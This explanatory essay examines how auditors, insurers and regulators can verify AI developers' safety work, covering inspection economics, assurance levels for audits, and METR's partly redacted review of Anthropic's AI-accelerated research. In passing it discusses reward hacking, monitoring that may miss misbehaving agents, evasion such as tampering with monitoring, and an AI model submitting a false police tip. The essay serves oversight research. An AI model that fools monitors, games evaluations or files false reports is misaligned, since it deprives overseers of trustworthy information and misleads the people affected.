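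A central fund to pay evaluators would do less to keep their reports honest if developers still chose who got the work, as borrowers do with rating agencies. Bills that would license verifiers have the same weakness if they let developers pick their own. Larger penalties look like the weakest remedy for small nonprofit evaluators, which have little to lose beyond their reputations and future work.

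### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test AI evaluators much as Gujarat's auditors were tested. They would hide known faults in some copies of openly available models, leave other copies unaltered to count false alarms, and ask evaluators to examine both. A company acting as the developer would choose and pay the evaluator for some models, while for others an outside official would choose the evaluator and a central fund would pay. Each evaluator should work under both systems, so that differences in skill between evaluators do not affect the comparison.

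In Gujarat, false readings of compliance fell from about 29% to 5%. If AI evaluators' false all-clears fell by as much, such a trial would need only about 40 reports on faulty models under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect were half as large, it would need about 200 under each. Both numbers would be higher if reports by the same evaluator tended to contain the same mistakes.

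The trial could also separate the effect of who pays the evaluator from the effect of who chooses it, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. In one group the developer would pay but an outsider would choose the evaluator, and in another the developer would choose but the fund would pay. If evaluators were honest whenever an outsider chose them, governments could let developers keep paying. If evaluators reported equally well in every group, it would mean that reputation was mainly what kept them honest, and Weil's worry about lenient verifiers would look exaggerated, at least for the kinds of faults that researchers know how to plant.

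## How much of a developer's safety effort can outsiders observe?

Even an honest evaluator can report only what it observes. Courts judging care, insurers setting premiums, verifiers issuing certificates and customers choosing a model face the same limit, because they must rely on signals of a developer's safety effort. Poor signals also increase the rent that a payer must leave to a party it cannot fine.

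The signals do not have to be very accurate. In the running example, an insurer that has sold the developer $2 billion of cover can use audits that are right only 58% of the time to get the developer to run its $10 million of tests. The practical questions are which kinds of access make an audit that accurate and how often someone has to carry one out.

### How often to inspect

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, work out how often a buyer should inspect when inspections cost money. The buyer could be a government agency that buys AI systems from developers. Each developer chooses how hard to work on the product and, separately, whether to pay for safety measures. If it skips them, it risks a disaster. For each developer, the agency sets the share of the product's value that it pays and the chance that it inspects. An inspection shows for certain whether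 the developer took the safety measures but reveals nothing about the rest of its work. A developer that fails an inspection or causes a disaster gets no pay, but the agency cannot fine it.

Suppose a system is worth $200 million to the agency. Building it costs the developer $30 million and testing it costs another $10 million. Testing removes a 1% chance of disaster. If the agency pays a 20% share, or $40 million, a developer that tests just covers its costs. One that skips the tests saves $10 million and will probably still collect the $40 million. To deter this, the agency must inspect with a probability of at least

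β = 1 − (1 − s/P)/(1 − α),

where s is the cost of testing, P is the payment and α is the chance of disaster without testing. Here β is about 24%, so the agency can leave three systems in four uninspected.

Occasional inspections are enough when the developer has much more to lose than it saves by cheating. If the developer's only cost were the $10 million of testing and the agency paid exactly that, the agency would have to inspect every time. The agency needs no inspections if αP is at least s, because the developer will then test rather than risk losing its pay in a disaster. With a 1% risk, that would take a payment of $1 billion, five times what the system is worth. Fallah and Jordan prove that no share of the reward is enough on its own if α is below the cost of safety divided by the product's highest expected value, a threshold of 5% here.

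The agency does best by finding the lowest inspection rate that works at each level of pay, then choosing the level of pay that leaves it with the most after both costs. In the example, this is the level with the lowest total in the table.

| Payment | Inspection rate | Developer's profit | Total cost if an inspection costs $1 million | Total cost if it costs $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 24% | None | $40.2 million | $137 million |
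| $50 million | 19% | $10 million | $50.2 million | $127 million |
| $64 million | 15% | $24 million | $64.1 million | $123 million |
| $100 million | 9% | $60 million | $100.1 million | $136 million |

When inspections are cheap, the agency should pay as little as it can and inspect about a quarter of the time. If an inspection costs $400 million, as it might if it delayed an important system by months or leaked valuable secrets, the agency should inspect less often and pay $24 million more than the developer's costs. More expensive safety measures also raise the payment, but they can raise or lower the inspection rate, because the higher payment gives the developer more to lose.

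Fallah and Jordan consider an agency with a limited number of inspectors and two groups of developers that differ only in how much they cost to inspect. If there are enough developers, and pay alone could motivate all of them, the agency never inspects the expensive group and pays it more instead. This gives developers a reason to be hard to inspect. A law that made developers pay for their own inspections would weaken this incentive.

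Inspections in the model never make mistakes, which is an optimistic assumption for AI. If an inspection detected skipped tests only half the time, the agency would have to inspect 48% of systems at the $40 million price. If it detected them less than 24% of the time, even inspecting every system would not be enough.

### Work that nobody measures

Inspectors also influence how a developer divides its effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when someone has several tasks, rewarding the ones that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI models that learn from scores. Its equations also fit a developer that wants a good safety score.

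Suppose a developer has 100 engineers. Some work on improving its result on a published safety test, and the rest protect the model from theft, which no outsider measures. Both tasks matter equally, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the number of engineers assigned to it, so the best split is 50 and 50. If customers' interest in the score makes a gain on the test worth twice as much to the developer as an equal gain in security, it assigns 80 engineers to the test and 20 to security. If the gain is worth three times as much, it assigns 90 and 10. The benefit measured by the test is then 34% higher than under the even split, but the total benefit is 11% lower, so an outsider who saw only the score would think the developer had become safer when it had become less safe.

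The total number of engineers is fixed in this example. If the reward led the developer to hire more people for the test, security might not suffer. But an insurer that gives a discount for a test score, or a verifier that certifies one, should expect some of the improvement in the score to come from shifting effort away from work it cannot see.

The problem may be worse for AI agents, because the number of behaviors to check grows faster than the number of tools an agent can use. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that separate tests would miss, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 behaviors to check and one with 20 has at least 210. Evaluators who can run only one check per tool would cover 18% of the behaviors with 10 tools and less than 10% with 20. Wang and Huang find the same trend if only a fixed fraction of the pairs interact.

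Measures of effort can mislead in the same way as measures of results. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative and said that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Developers have no common method for calculating such figures. If an insurer rewarded a higher percentage, a developer could get the reward by reclassifying ordinary work as safety research.

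### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can resist this kind of gaming by choosing what to examine after the developer has done the work, but it then needs access to more than one published test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance by what an auditor can see and how much it must take on trust.

| Level | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
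|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Remote use of several versions of a model for a few weeks or months, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, safety documents, incident records and staff, for at least several months | The developer's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
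| 3, high | Full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety, for several years | The developer has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The developer has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

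The difference between the two lowest levels matters most for the running example. A level 1 auditor largely relies on the developer's own account of how it works, so a developer could describe $10 million of tests that it never ran. A level 2 auditor would rerun a sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000–600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Paying a few hundred thousand dollars more to confirm $10 million of testing seems good value, especially if the auditor only has to visit a quarter of the time.

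Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels infeasible but thought enough investment might make them possible during 2027. The many co-authors include Ball, Weil and Trout, who disagree about safe harbors and insurance. They also include employees of several evaluators, which would gain from a larger market for audits.

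Economists call one signal more informative than another if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding noise to it. Liu (2026) explains in *Blackwell Boundaries* that a monitor can degrade a detailed log, but a poor log may not support every decision that the detailed one would. Higher audit levels are more informative in this sense because each includes the access of the levels below it, and its auditors could ignore the extra information.

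Often neither of two separate audits is better for every purpose. One might raise an alarm about 90% of careless developers and 30% of careful ones, and another about 60% of careless developers and 5% of careful ones. A regulator deciding where to look more closely might prefer the first audit, but a court deciding whether to award damages would have more reason to trust an alarm from the second.

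### What METR learned at Anthropic

Some of the best recent evidence about what access reveals concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup affects how much safety work the company has promised to do, though it does not measure safety effort. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold of AI letting it make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

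Outsiders had struggled to check Anthropic's earlier claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey whose details were not public. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

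In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

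The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR reached this estimate after eleven weeks of access, from mid-August to late October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on how Anthropic trains them, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff.

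Access to the unreleased models clearly changed what an outsider could conclude. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that their scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone. The scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

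Measurements were also more useful than staff opinion. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Individual productivity differs from a company's pace of progress, but an outsider who had only the staff polls could have badly overestimated how much that pace had increased.

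METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| Question | METR's answer | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate | The benchmark trend, but not much of the other evidence |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 80%, as a best guess | Little of the reasoning behind the figure |
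| Will something soon slow progress down? | No sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months | The conclusion, but not the analysis of possible obstacles |

METR's team had some internal disagreements and could not publish its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where a second opinion would be most useful.

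Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it does not rule out letting a second evaluator read them in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

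METR's work resembled a level 2 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, in its length and its access to records and staff. But METR did not ask for or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it could not repeat the company's tests. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

METR's other work in 2026 suggests that evidence about safety may be easier to publish than evidence about what makes research faster. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Apart from cases noted in the report, no redacted information mattered to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the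 whole review. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so they could not check it against the underlying data.

### Incidents that come to light late

An evaluator with full access to a developer's records can still miss problems that the developer has not noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

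Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a longer lapse, in which the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. To its credit, Anthropic reported both problems itself. But anyone judging its safety effort during those eleven months would have relied on a protection that was partly missing.

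Delays like these weaken every incentive that depends on incidents. Suppose a developer replaces a model after six months and incidents take two months to come to light. A third of the incidents emerge only after the model has been replaced, too late for customers to refuse it or for an insurer to raise its premium. Legal reporting deadlines shorten only part of the delay. If the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can take months to find one and still report it on time.

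Published monitoring figures are hard to interpret. Business Today reported that Anthropic's monitoring system reviewed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A rate this low could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

### How to measure what an audit reveals

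A developer could find out which explanation is right by planting harmless violations among its agents' actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80 out of 100, its true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. An outside evaluator should choose and plant the violations so that the developer cannot prepare for them. The same exercise would show how long detection takes. Developers should publish the time from detection to disclosure as a separate figure, because better monitoring would speed up detection, while a legal deadline would speed up disclosure.

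To test whether auditors can recognize safety effort, researchers need cases where they already know who made the effort. They could give 60 engineering teams the same openly available model and randomly choose half to receive the time and money for proper safety work. The other teams would skip that work and earn a bonus if they passed the audit. Auditors who did not know the assignments would then try to identify which teams had done the work.

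It would take roughly sixty audits to show that auditors who are right 75% of the time exceed the 58% accuracy that the insurer in the running example needs. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, sixty level 1 audits would cost $18–36 million, so the experiment would probably have to use small models and shorter audits. Repeating it with more access would show how much each level adds to accuracy. If auditors with only remote access did no better than 58%, insurers and verifiers would have good reason to insist on level 2.

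Researchers would also have to keep replacing the tests that auditors use. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Outsiders may therefore learn much less about a new model from an audit that was accurate for the previous one.

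An experiment could also measure how much redactions limit what the public can learn. One group of forecasters would read METR's full report in confidence, while another would read the public version. Both would predict results that Anthropic will later disclose, such as its next models' benchmark scores and the number of serious incidents. If the two groups did equally well, the redacted evidence would matter less to the public than METR suggests.
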